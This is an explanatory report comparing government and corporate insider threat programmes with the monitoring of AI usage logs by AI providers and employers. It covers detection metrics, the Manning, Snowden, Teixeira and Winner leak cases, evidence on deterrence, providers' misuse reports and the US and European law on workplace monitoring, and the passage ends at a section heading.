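# Monitoring AI use for misuse: lessons from insider threat programmes

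## What insider threat programmes and AI usage logs are, and how far they compare

An insider threat programme is the staff, rules and tools an organisation uses to try to prevent, detect and handle harm by people with authorised access to the organisation. The harm may be espionage, data theft, sabotage or violence, and the person who causes it may be a spy or merely careless. Monitoring of AI use is a newer practice that resembles these programmes. Companies that sell access to AI models search records of their customers' use for signs of fraud, hacking or planned violence, and employers have begun to keep records of how their own staff use AI tools.

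Insider threat programmes are older than AI monitoring, and people setting up AI monitoring could learn from their audits, court cases, successful detections and embarrassments. How much they can learn depends on how similar the two activities are.

### The American programmes

President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. According to the White House, it came out of the work of a committee formed after WikiLeaks published classified files leaked by Chelsea Manning. *Executive Order 13587* (2011), published in the Federal Register, requires every agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to run an insider threat programme, put a senior official in charge of safeguarding and report on its own compliance each year. It also created a National Insider Threat Task Force to write common rules and check on the agencies. Under the order, the new bodies "shall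 not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower statutes protect.

The rules followed in November 2012, the year before Edward Snowden's leaks. They contain twenty-six minimum standards, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which draws on assessments of more than 97 departments and agencies. The standards also cover contractors with security clearances. The policy defines an insider threat as the threat that someone will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States (National Insider Threat Task Force, *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, 2011).

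Much of the information comes from user activity monitoring, which means recording what identified people do on an organisation's systems, from log-ins and file access to keystrokes and screen images. On the government's national security systems the requirements are heavy. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) lists five capabilities that an agency must have:

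- keystroke monitoring
- capture of full application content, such as email and chat
- screen capture
- file shadowing, which follows a document after someone renames or moves it
- attribution of all this data to a specific user

Staff know about all of this monitoring. Employees with clearances sign an agreement that acknowledges it, and a banner on the network reminds them of it.

A central team then combines the monitoring data with information from other offices. The National Insider Threat Task Force's standards give that team access to polygraph reports, travel records, financial disclosures, payroll files and disciplinary files, among other records. Pooling helps because single facts tend to be weak evidence. A log-in at two in the morning means little by itself, but it is more concerning if the person also faces disciplinary action and has just failed to report a foreign trip, and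 no single office would have seen all three facts.

Insider threat programmes also draw on reports from colleagues. Agencies must train cleared employees to recognise and report warning signs, first within 30 days of their start and then every year. They must also give these employees a secure electronic channel for reporting.

When the team finds something suspicious, it opens an inquiry to establish whether there is a threat. The team documents what it does and, if the suspicion holds up, refers the case to a security office, an inspector general or the FBI. Lawyers and privacy officials must help design the programme, and the task force's 2024 guide adds whistleblower protection officials to the list.

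Private companies have copied much of this. Firms that do classified work for the government must have a programme, and others choose to. Inside Privacy's *Insider Threats* describes guidance on assembling an insider threat team that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in January 2026 with private operators of critical infrastructure in mind.

### Rules, baselines and blocked transfers

Most of the software behind these programmes does one of three jobs. One is rule-based alerting, which compares events with conditions written in advance. When an event meets a condition, the system raises an alert, a signal that an event, session or account needs a closer look. *Technical Detection Methods for Insider Risk Management* (Costa, 2020), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat centre, gives examples. A failed attempt to install software produces a low-priority alert.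 If a user installs a program that is not on the approved list, the system produces a high-priority alert and starts to record that user more closely. Some rules combine several sources, such as a rule that raises an alert when someone creates a new account, their job does not include creating accounts, and there is no help-desk ticket requesting one.

Anomaly detection software doesn't need such a list. It builds a baseline of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Alexander (2019), in *Conducting User Activity Monitoring Using Existing IT Infrastructure*, recommends knowing what is normal for the employee, their section and the whole organisation.

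Data loss prevention tools inspect data leaving an organisation by email, printer or USB stick, and can stop the transfer as well as report it.

Rules catch only the behaviour their writers thought of, and flagging unusual behaviour mostly turns up innocent activity. Alexander suggests treating a job search on company time as a trigger, because departing employees may take data with them. Some do, but many people look for jobs and steal nothing. Alexander also expects that user activity monitoring could easily double the number of events a security team has to investigate. Costa adds that false alarms about insiders can do more damage than false alarms about outside attackers. This is probably because a false alert about an unknown internet address wastes an analyst's time, while one about a colleague puts a named person under suspicion.

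### Four numbers for judging an alert system

Suppose a system watches 100 people, of whom 4 are doing something harmful. It flags 15 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless | 12 | 84 | 96 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of monitored people who are harmful, here 4 of 100, or 4%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, 3 of 4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 12 of 96, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 3 of 15, or 20%.

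So if a system finds three quarters of the wrongdoers and flags one in eight innocent people, four of every five people it flags are innocent. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls further as harm becomes rarer. The same measures may give very different results for accounts, sessions and single events, because one harmful account can produce thousands of harmless events.

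Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in practice, because nobody has a list of the people the system missed. Staff can estimate it with a seeded test, in which they place simulated misuse among real activity and count how much of it the monitoring finds.

### What an AI usage log contains

An AI usage log records interactions with an AI system. It includes the account, the time, the prompts, the outputs, any safety flags, and any tool calls, which are actions the model issues during a task, such as a web search or a command. A provider, the company that runs the model, can use these logs to monitor its customers, and an employer can use them to monitor its staff's use of AI.

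OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, keeps abuse monitoring logs on developers who build software on its models. The logs may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that sort text into acceptable and suspect. By default OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, but some approved customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI discards their prompts and outputs after processing each request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists these ways of finding misuse: classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models, user reports, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Human reviewers may then look at what these methods flag. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a counterpart to the anomaly detection in insider threat programmes. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025),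 it compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical patterns of use.

The volume of account bans at AI companies has no parallel in insider threat work. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Roughly one appeal in nine succeeded, but the error rate across all bans can't be worked out from these figures. The number of appeals was only about 3.5% of the number of bans, and someone with many throwaway accounts has little reason to contest the loss of one. Anthropic's bans also cover breaches that are not misuse in the ordinary sense, such as using Claude from a country it does not serve.

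Employers' logs of AI use vary widely in how much they record. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for companies introducing Claude, distinguishes audit logs, which record who did what and when but not prompts or answers, from the Compliance API, which lets a company retrieve the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, each session record from those two products, which do office and programming tasks, contains prompts, responses and tool activity, along with a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* adds drafted emails, spreadsheet formulas and document text from its add-ins for Microsoft's office programs.

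### Where the comparison holds

Insider threat teams and AI monitors both watch authorised users, such as a clerk with a valid password or an AI customer with a valid account. Locks and firewalls are little help against misuse by people who already have access, so monitors have to judge conduct.

The conduct is also hard to judge, because harmful and harmless acts can look identical. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, a scheme that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. An insider threat analyst who sees an engineer copy a folder the week before a holiday has the same problem. What people write can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people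 talk about violence in fictional, historical and political ways, and that automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

Harm is often visible only across many actions, so insider threat teams pool records. The AI equivalent is cross-session detection, which looks for misuse across many interactions or accounts instead of within one interaction. Sumers and colleagues built a system that does this. A model first summarises each interaction, including the user's apparent intent. It then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing particular interactions for a human to check. Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough for deciding about harm, but that figure doesn't measure how much misuse the whole system misses.

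Of the similarities between the two, rarity needs the most careful treatment. Spies are rare among cleared staff, and grave misuse is probably rare among AI customers. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour that Sumers and colleagues reported from real users was a limited amount of advertising spam, though they were studying one product in its first months. Ordinary abuse seems common, given 11.4 million bans in half a year. A provider therefore faces many spammers and fraudsters and a very small number of people planning grave harm. Insider threat experience applies mainly to the small group.

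### Where it breaks down

An employer has interviewed its staff, perhaps vetted them, and knows their duties and usual hours. An AI provider may know little more about an account holder than an email address and a means of payment. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes identifying who is behind an activity only "where the evidence allows". When the customer is a company with its own app, one account may cover thousands of users.

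This weakens the baseline of expected behaviour on which much insider threat detection relies. A payroll clerk who opens engineering drawings is acting outside their job, but an AI customer who moves from recipes to organic chemistry in an afternoon has no defined role to depart from. A provider also has no disciplinary records or colleagues' reports to consult, so even sound insider threat findings about resentment, debt or trouble at work are of little use to it.

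Employers and AI providers also have different ways to respond. An employer can talk to the person, ask their manager for an explanation or quietly narrow their access. A provider can warn, restrict or ban a customer, but a banned customer may return within an hour under another name. For this reason, OpenAI bans a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones.

An AI provider often has better evidence of intent than an insider threat programme does. A file log can show that someone copied 400 documents but not why, whereas people have to tell an AI model what they want before it can help them, often in full sentences. The monitoring system of Sumers and colleagues flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors even though its list of harms had not covered them. But users can lie about their purpose, and an adaptive adversary, someone who changes their behaviour to evade monitoring, will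 give an innocent one.

The same openness makes the logs more intrusive. People bring fear, anger and distress to ChatGPT, as OpenAI acknowledges, and try out half-formed ideas that they would not put in a memo. A list of opened files contains none of this. Full user activity monitoring comes closer, since it captures keystrokes and chats, but it applies to cleared staff who signed an agreement and work on government systems, not to a member of the public asking about an illness at home. Monitoring AI use risks a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful activity because they are, or think they are, being observed.

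Monitoring staff's AI use is much more like an insider threat programme when an employer does it than when an AI provider does. The employer knows its users by name, holds personnel files on them and often has a security team. Anthropic advises companies to include AI conversation records in whatever log review they already run. The employer's main difficulty is probably establishing a baseline for normal use, since habits of AI use are new and shift with every change of tool. Most of the insider threat evidence should therefore apply to employers with modest adjustment. The lessons about rare events and ambiguous acts should apply better to providers than those that depend on knowing the people being monitored.

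Anyone setting up AI monitoring first needs a realistic idea of what insider threat programmes have caught and missed. They then need to check what the law allows and decide what to record. After that, they need to set alert thresholds, decide how to handle each alert and avoid discouraging lawful use. The last tasks are to prepare for people who adapt to the monitoring and to test whether it works.

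## What insider threat monitoring has caught and missed

Monitoring can reduce harm in three ways. It can deter people who expect to be caught, reveal misuse early enough for someone to step in, and help investigators reconstruct what happened afterwards. The evidence is good for reconstruction, fairly good for deterring petty, repeated wrongdoing, and weak for early detection of the rare, serious cases that insider threat programmes exist to stop.

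Three American leakers show why early detection is hard. In each case, a colleague noticed something odd months before the leak came to light, but no effective action followed.

### Manning: suspicions that stayed in the office

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. Her immediate supervisor, Jihrleah Showman, testified at the court-martial that she had suspected Manning was a spy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s supervisor describes brawl, suspicions he was a spy* (2013). Showman described Manning as nervous and stealthy, and said Manning spent long hours alone. She also said she had told a more senior supervisor, Master Sergeant Paul Adkins, that Manning had made a disloyal remark and might be a spy. Courthouse News reported that she admitted under cross-examination that she had never put the remark in her written reports, so hindsight may have partly shaped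 her account.

Other signs are better documented. In December 2009 Manning overturned a table of computers while another soldier was counselling her about lateness. Adkins wrote a memo about blank stares and "bizarre behavior", but according to The Washington Times (2013) it was "for the record" and he did not send it to a superior. According to AP's *Boss*, a report from the sentencing hearing, Adkins testified that Manning ideally would not have deployed because of her mental health problems, but the Army needed her skills. The Army later reprimanded and demoted him, and took action against 15 people in all.

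None of this was evidence of leaking. A soldier who throws furniture in a war zone is far more likely to be in distress than to be copying diplomatic cables. But distress was reason enough to offer help and temporarily suspend access, even without proof of leaking.

An Army investigator later used server logs to show that Manning had searched the classified network for "WikiLeaks" from December 2009 onwards. But a tip from an outsider exposed her. Manning confessed in an online chat to Adrian Lamo, a convicted hacker, who gave the chat logs to law enforcement, according to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*. She was arrested in May 2010.

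The Pentagon's first remedy combined blocking with monitoring. *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2011) reports that by March 2011 the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable media on most terminals of the network concerned. On the few machines where people could still write to a disc, new software reported every attempt immediately. Blocking an action that almost nobody needs is more dependable than watching for its abuse, and it makes the remaining alerts easier to interpret. An employer can do the same with AI tools, for example by blocking uploads from its most sensitive folders.

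### Snowden: copying that looked like his job

Edward Snowden worked as a contract systems administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The fullest official account, a House Intelligence Committee review completed in September 2016, dates the start of his mass downloading to 12 July 2012, almost eleven months before the first newspaper story about his leaks.

Snowden copied files in bulk with two ordinary tools that NSA made available to its administrators, and saved them on his personal network drive. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that the drive was unusually full and asked him about it. According to the committee's review, Snowden answered that he was downloading software patches, which fitted his duties. The copying also set off no alert for abnormal traffic, because his job included moving large numbers of files between servers.

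He also knew what NSA recorded. The agency logged every action on its standard desktop machines, and an attempt to take data off the network would have alerted security staff. Snowden asked for a different kind of workstation, common at the site, that had a loophole. The committee found no evidence that NSA knew about this vulnerability. After he changed jobs in March 2013, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours to remove documents, though he had no work reason to be there.

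Opinions differ on how hard Snowden was to catch. The Durango Herald reported that investigators thought his methods were unsophisticated and that the NSA should have detected them easily, and that officials could not explain why web-crawling software on a classified system had not exposed him. The committee's finding about his duties partly explains this, because a limit on download volume would have constantly flagged honest administrators. A rule that flagged administrators for searching colleagues' personal drives, which Snowden also did, might have worked better because fewer people have an innocent reason to do that. Monitors of AI use will also risk flagging honest security professionals, whose requests to test a network can look the same as an attacker's.

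Some of the monitoring covered the wrong systems. According to The Cipher Brief, two auditors checked Snowden's searches in the system for intercepted communications, but he took presentations and documents stored outside it. Similarly, an employer that logs only its approved AI assistant won't see what staff paste into personal AI accounts.

Information also failed to pass between agencies. In 2010 the CIA refused Snowden access because of an entry about him in a shared clearance database. NSA had checked that database in 2009, before it could see the entry, and the function that should have alerted it to changes wasn't working. The committee could not tell whether NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the entry.

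The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and other critics reject the House Intelligence Committee's conclusions. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and its information from the co-workers came through officials who had read reports of interviews with them. This is a good reason to be wary of its judgements about his motives and character. Its account of how he copied the files is probably more reliable, because it rests mainly on NSA technical documents.

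Snowden's employer began looking for him on 3 June 2013, after he failed to return from leave. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the first story based on his leaks appeared.

### Teixeira: supervisors who knew and did not report

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty. The executive summary of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) sets out four occasions on which people in his unit saw him take an interest in intelligence that he didn't need for his work:

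- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret websites. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copy information onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred it, but nobody checked what the note said or whether he shredded it. The supervisor and another member of the unit wrote a memo.
- On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and cited what seemed to be secret material. He received an order to stop his "deep dives", and there was a second memo.
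- On 30 January 2023 a colleague caught him viewing intelligence again. After a third memo and some internal discussion, the squadron gave security officials a much-reduced version of events, without the memos.

The Inspector General found that three people understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so. Unit members feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General concluded that the leak might have been several months shorter if any of the three had come forward.

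Their silence also had practical causes. Formally disciplining some members meant coordinating with an office in another state, which took time, and supervisors may have preferred an informal memo. The unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings, so an administrator reading intelligence didn't look clearly out of place. Some staff believed that a clearance entitled them to read anything they could find on the network.

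A concern had to pass from the unit to the wing's security office and then to a higher command before it reached the Air Force's central insider threat team. Night-shift staff in the unit could work alone for hours, and no controls monitored what they printed. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people after the investigation, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

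For an employer that monitors AI use, the fear of overreaction is probably the most useful detail in the case. If people can only ignore a colleague's odd behaviour or start a process that may end that colleague's career, many decent people will ignore it. At an AI provider, a reviewer who sees a worrying conversation may hesitate to pass it on for similar reasons.

### A leaker found within days

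Logs are much more useful once investigators know what to look for. In May 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, printed a classified report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept. According to the FBI's affidavit, the outlet approached the government about the document on 30 May. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner among them had been in email contact with the outlet from a work computer. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, two days before the article appeared.

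Investigators reconstructed the leak in less than a week, but they started only because journalists brought a copy of the report to the government. An alert probably could not have identified the leaker on the day she printed it. Flagging everyone who printed that report would have had a precision of one in six, and only if someone already knew which report would leak. Precision would have been far lower across everything that NSA staff print.

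AI providers are well placed to reconstruct misuse after the fact. If police or a victim bring them a phishing message or a piece of malicious code, they can search their logs for the account that produced it, unless the customer has zero data retention. Reconstruction may still prevent harm if the offender is going to strike again, which is common in fraud, but it does little against someone who needs the model's help only once.

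### What auditors found

The cases above might mean that monitoring fails, or only that agencies had not finished installing it. Official audits give some support to the second explanation.

NSA had not installed the latest version of software meant to prevent further leaks after the WikiLeaks affair at the Hawaii site where Snowden worked, because the site lacked the bandwidth, according to Time's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site*, which cites Reuters. Intelligence agencies as a whole then missed an October 2013 deadline to have such software fully in use, according to a Reuters report quoted in Emptywheel's *The Spooks Will Never Have Their Software Self-Spying Working*.

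The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at six parts of the Defense Department in *Insider Threats* (2015). All six had begun to apply the national minimum standards, but only three had developed a baseline of normal activity.

Three years after the Snowden leaks, NSA was still behind on improving its internal security, although it had more reason than any other agency to act quickly. An audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, completed in 2016, found that NSA had not fully implemented software to monitor its most powerful users or meaningfully cut the number of people who could download and transfer top-secret data. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes these findings from a press account. According to the House Intelligence Committee, as of August 2016 NSA had still not completed four of the security improvements it had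 planned after the leaks.

So a plan for monitoring should allow years before the system works as designed. The bottleneck will probably be different for AI. An AI provider already processes every prompt on computers it controls, so it doesn't have to install software on thousands of remote machines. It is more likely to run short of people to read what the software flags. An employer whose staff use several AI products has an installation problem closer to NSA's, because each product keeps its own records and some keep few records.

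These audits measured whether agencies had put controls in place, not what share of insiders the controls caught. An agency could therefore meet all twenty-six minimum standards and still miss an insider like Snowden.

### Who notices

Carnegie Mellon University's insider threat researchers and the US Secret Service studied 23 insider incidents in banks and other financial firms. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) reports that people with no responsibility for security detected about three in five of the incidents. Customers alone detected roughly a third. A companion study (Keeney and colleagues, 2005) covered 49 cases of computer sabotage. In most of them, people noticed the sabotage only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working. System logs were then the most common means of identifying the saboteur, which is consistent with the Winner case.

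*Occupational Fraud 2024*, a larger and newer collection from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases of fraud by employees. Tips exposed 43% of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit exposed 14% and automated monitoring about 5%.

The low figure for software should be read with caution because these collections include only discovered cases, so they cannot show how many insiders escaped detection. They may also leave out some cases where software worked. If a tool blocks a suspicious transfer and a manager speaks privately to the employee, the incident will probably never reach a prosecutor or a researcher. Many of the organisations also had little or no monitoring software, especially in the Carnegie Mellon cases, which are more than twenty years old.

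Even so, both the collections and the leak cases show that people notice a lot of what software misses. An employer should therefore treat a trusted reporting channel as part of its AI monitoring. Providers can instead hear from victims, other companies, researchers and police, if they set up a place to send reports and have someone read them.

Software may also do better on AI logs than it did on bank records, because prompts reveal more about intent than ledger entries do. Case collections from banks can't show how large that advantage would be.

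### Does monitoring deter?

Officials often assume that monitoring deters insiders. Two senior Pentagon officials told Congress, in written answers published in February 2012 (Federation of American Scientists, 2012), that simply knowing about the monitoring of their classified network "creates deterrence of willful mischief", but they offered no measurement of this effect. Five months later Snowden, who knew a good deal about NSA's monitoring, began his downloads on another agency's network.

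Better evidence comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), which studied 392 restaurants from five chains in 38 American states. All of them adopted software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters and bartenders. For instance, a server might take a customer's cash and then cancel the sale, or move a drink from a paid bill onto another table's bill. Each week the software sent managers a report naming the servers responsible for the most blatant cases.

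The study is strong because restaurants received the software on different dates, which depended on the travel schedule of the supplier's installation team, not on how much theft a restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare the change in a restaurant after installation with the change over the same weeks in restaurants that did not have the software yet. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the restaurants at once, such as a holiday or a recession.

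Detectable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%, and sales of drinks, the main target of theft, rose by about 10.5%.

The drop came from servers who stayed and changed their behaviour. Servers with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report naming them, which suggests that managers weren't firing them. The abstract of the published version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the gains mainly to changed behaviour rather than staff turnover.

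The gap between $24 and $2,975 is puzzling. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, and a small rise in tip percentages supports this. They also accept that the software may have stopped a lot of theft that it could not detect. The 22% figure has a related weakness, because the same software both discouraged the theft and measured it. A server who switched to a method the software did not recognise would appear to have stopped stealing. The higher revenue makes it unlikely that servers did this on a large scale, but some may have.

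How far this carries over depends on the kind of wrongdoing. The restaurant servers stole small sums repeatedly, under their own names, and wanted to keep their jobs. An employee who pastes client data into an unapproved chatbot to save an hour is in a similar position, so visible monitoring may well change their behaviour. Manning and Snowden acted from conviction, and Snowden planned to leave the country. Someone like that would mostly treat monitoring as an obstacle to plan around.

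Providers have less leverage over their users than a restaurant has over its waiters, because a waiter can lose a job, while a banned spammer loses only an account and perhaps a few minutes. Monitoring can still make abuse harder, since each new account may need a new phone number or payment card, but the restaurant results are little evidence of how much abuse that prevents.

### What providers' threat reports establish

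Leading AI providers publish reports on the misuse they have found. These reports are the closest thing to a public record of what AI monitoring catches, and they show that it catches serious operations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, from hacking and fraud to biological misuse, and the people behind them include criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents case studies of scams, covert influence campaigns and attempts to approach American officials. Earlier public warnings from the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm support OpenAI's account of one scam, in which fraudsters posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud.

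Both reports cover selected cases. Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse. Investigators can learn from such cases what to look for, but not which kinds of misuse are common or whether misuse is rising.

Each entry in both is a disrupted operation, which may be anything from a lone user to a criminal business with several departments, so adding up the entries would mean little. OpenAI refers to "a cluster" or "a small set" of accounts without giving a number.

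Providers sometimes disrupt an operation only after it has done harm. In some of Anthropic's cases, the attackers had already stolen large amounts of data, including more than a terabyte from one technology company. Closing those accounts may have prevented further attacks, but for the existing victims, monitoring only helped establish what had happened. Threat reports would be more informative if they gave the time between an account's first harmful request and its ban.

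A refusal or a ban can also push an operation elsewhere. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI gained useful information about the campaign but apparently did not prevent the harm.

Estimates of damage are even less reliable. For one romance scam, OpenAI relied mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it could not verify this. Some of the scammers asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". People this careless are easier to find than people who invent a cover story, so they are probably overrepresented in the published cases.

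These cases don't show how many operations the monitoring missed. Anthropic reports no misuse of its most capable models in them, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). That is reassuring only to the extent that its monitoring of those models would have caught misuse. Totals of banned accounts, such as Anthropic's 11.4 million in six months, also don't show how much misuse went undetected, and a rise in bans could come from more abuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

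A provider could roughly estimate how much misuse it catches by checking cases that other people discover independently. Suppose police and researchers uncover 40 scam operations that used a provider's model, and the provider had already banned 10 of them. Its recall for scams would be about 25% if those 40 were typical. They probably wouldn't be, since operations that police can find may also be easier for the provider to find, in which case the true figure would be lower. A seeded test avoids that problem, but its accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated misuse is.

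## Checking what the law allows before logging

Whether an organisation may monitor AI use depends on who it is, whom it monitors and where they are. A log of staff prompts that is lawful in New York can be illegal in Paris. The legal questions, in order, are whether the organisation may record AI use, whether it must tell people, who may read the record, how long to keep it, and when to hand it to someone else.

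### Permission to record in the United States

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, usually called the Wiretap Act, covers capturing messages while people send them. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages a service already holds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), the Wiretap Act generally makes it a crime to capture other people's communications without court approval unless one of the parties has agreed beforehand. That agreement is no defence if the person recording means to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

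The U.S. Code (2023) also makes a separate exception for companies that carry communications. Their staff may intercept and use messages in the normal course of their work if this is "a necessary incident" to running the service or protecting the company's rights or property.

An AI provider can probably use both exceptions. Searching for fraud on its own system protects its property, and its users accept terms that describe the monitoring. It can also argue that it is a party to the conversation, because the user is writing to its model. An employer that runs the system its staff use may qualify for the provider exception too. But the wording of that exception fits protecting a system better than checking how hard people work, so relying on consent is safer. Courts generally infer consent when an employee keeps using a system after clear notice that the employer monitors it.

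How far a long privacy policy counts as consent is still disputed. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had consented through the company's terms of use and privacy policy. A short notice on the log-in page is better evidence of consent because people are more likely to have read it.

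Some state laws are stricter than federal law. California's Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026) describes how this 1967 law against telephone taps became a common basis for suits over chatbots on company websites.

Public employers must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The Supreme Court set out the main test in O'Connor v. Ortega (1987), after officials at a state hospital searched the desk and files of a psychiatrist they suspected of misconduct. No opinion won a majority. Four justices would first ask whether the employee had a reasonable expectation of privacy, given how that workplace actually ran. If so, the employer doesn't need a warrant, but it needs a good reason to search and must keep the search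 in proportion to that reason. Justice Scalia, whose vote decided the case, would have allowed any work-related search that would be normal in a private company.

City of Ontario v. Quon (2010) applied this to text messages. A California police department issued pagers to its officers under a written policy that let it monitor their messages. But a lieutenant told Sergeant Jeff Quon that nobody would read his messages if he paid for going over the monthly limit. When several officers kept exceeding the limit, the chief had two months of transcripts reviewed to see whether the limit was too low for police work. Of the 456 messages Quon sent or received on duty in one month, at most 57 were about work, and some of the others were sexually explicit.

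The Court assumed that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy but still found the search lawful, because the city had a genuine work reason, looked at only two months and removed messages from his time off duty. A public employer that reads one person's prompts for a few weeks after an alert is in a similar position. The case offers much less support for having software read every employee's prompts all year. It also shows how a manager's casual promise can create doubt about a clear written policy.

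### Permission to record in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have one of six legal grounds before it handles personal data, which includes prompts linked to a named account. Consent is seldom a valid ground for employers, because staff are rarely free to refuse, so employers usually rely on a legitimate interest, such as protecting client files. The monitoring must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people monitored must not outweigh it. Prompts can also reveal illness, religion or union membership, which the GDPR protects more strictly, and a filter is unlikely to keep all of this information out of a complete log.

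The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, explained how to weigh workplace monitoring in Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with 45 pages of transcript, including intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him.

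By eleven votes to six, the Court ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It told national courts to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring before it began
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- what legitimate reasons it had, with stronger reasons needed for reading content than for recording that a message passed
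- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
- what safeguards the employee had

The employer had banned personal use, but the Court held that employers cannot abolish private social life at work. An employer therefore can't justify reading personal prompts just by pointing to a rule against writing them.

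French decisions give a better idea of the legal limits. The data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over staff monitoring that it called "excessively intrusive", according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024). After Amazon appealed, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million on 23 December 2025, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). Amazon has no ordinary appeal left within France.

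The CNIL had found the measurements unlawful, but the court accepted them because each was narrow and did not track every short pause. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, one flagged items that a worker scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, which might indicate a handling error. Another recorded a scanner as idle only after ten minutes.

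In December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000 over a more intrusive system, which combined continuous filming of staff with software that took regular screenshots of their computers and counted pauses in typing as inactivity. A complete prompt log is more like those screenshots than like Amazon's scanner alerts, because it captures whatever the person was doing, including private matters. An employer in France would find it easier to defend a tool that flags uploads of client files than one that keeps every conversation.

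### Telling people about the monitoring

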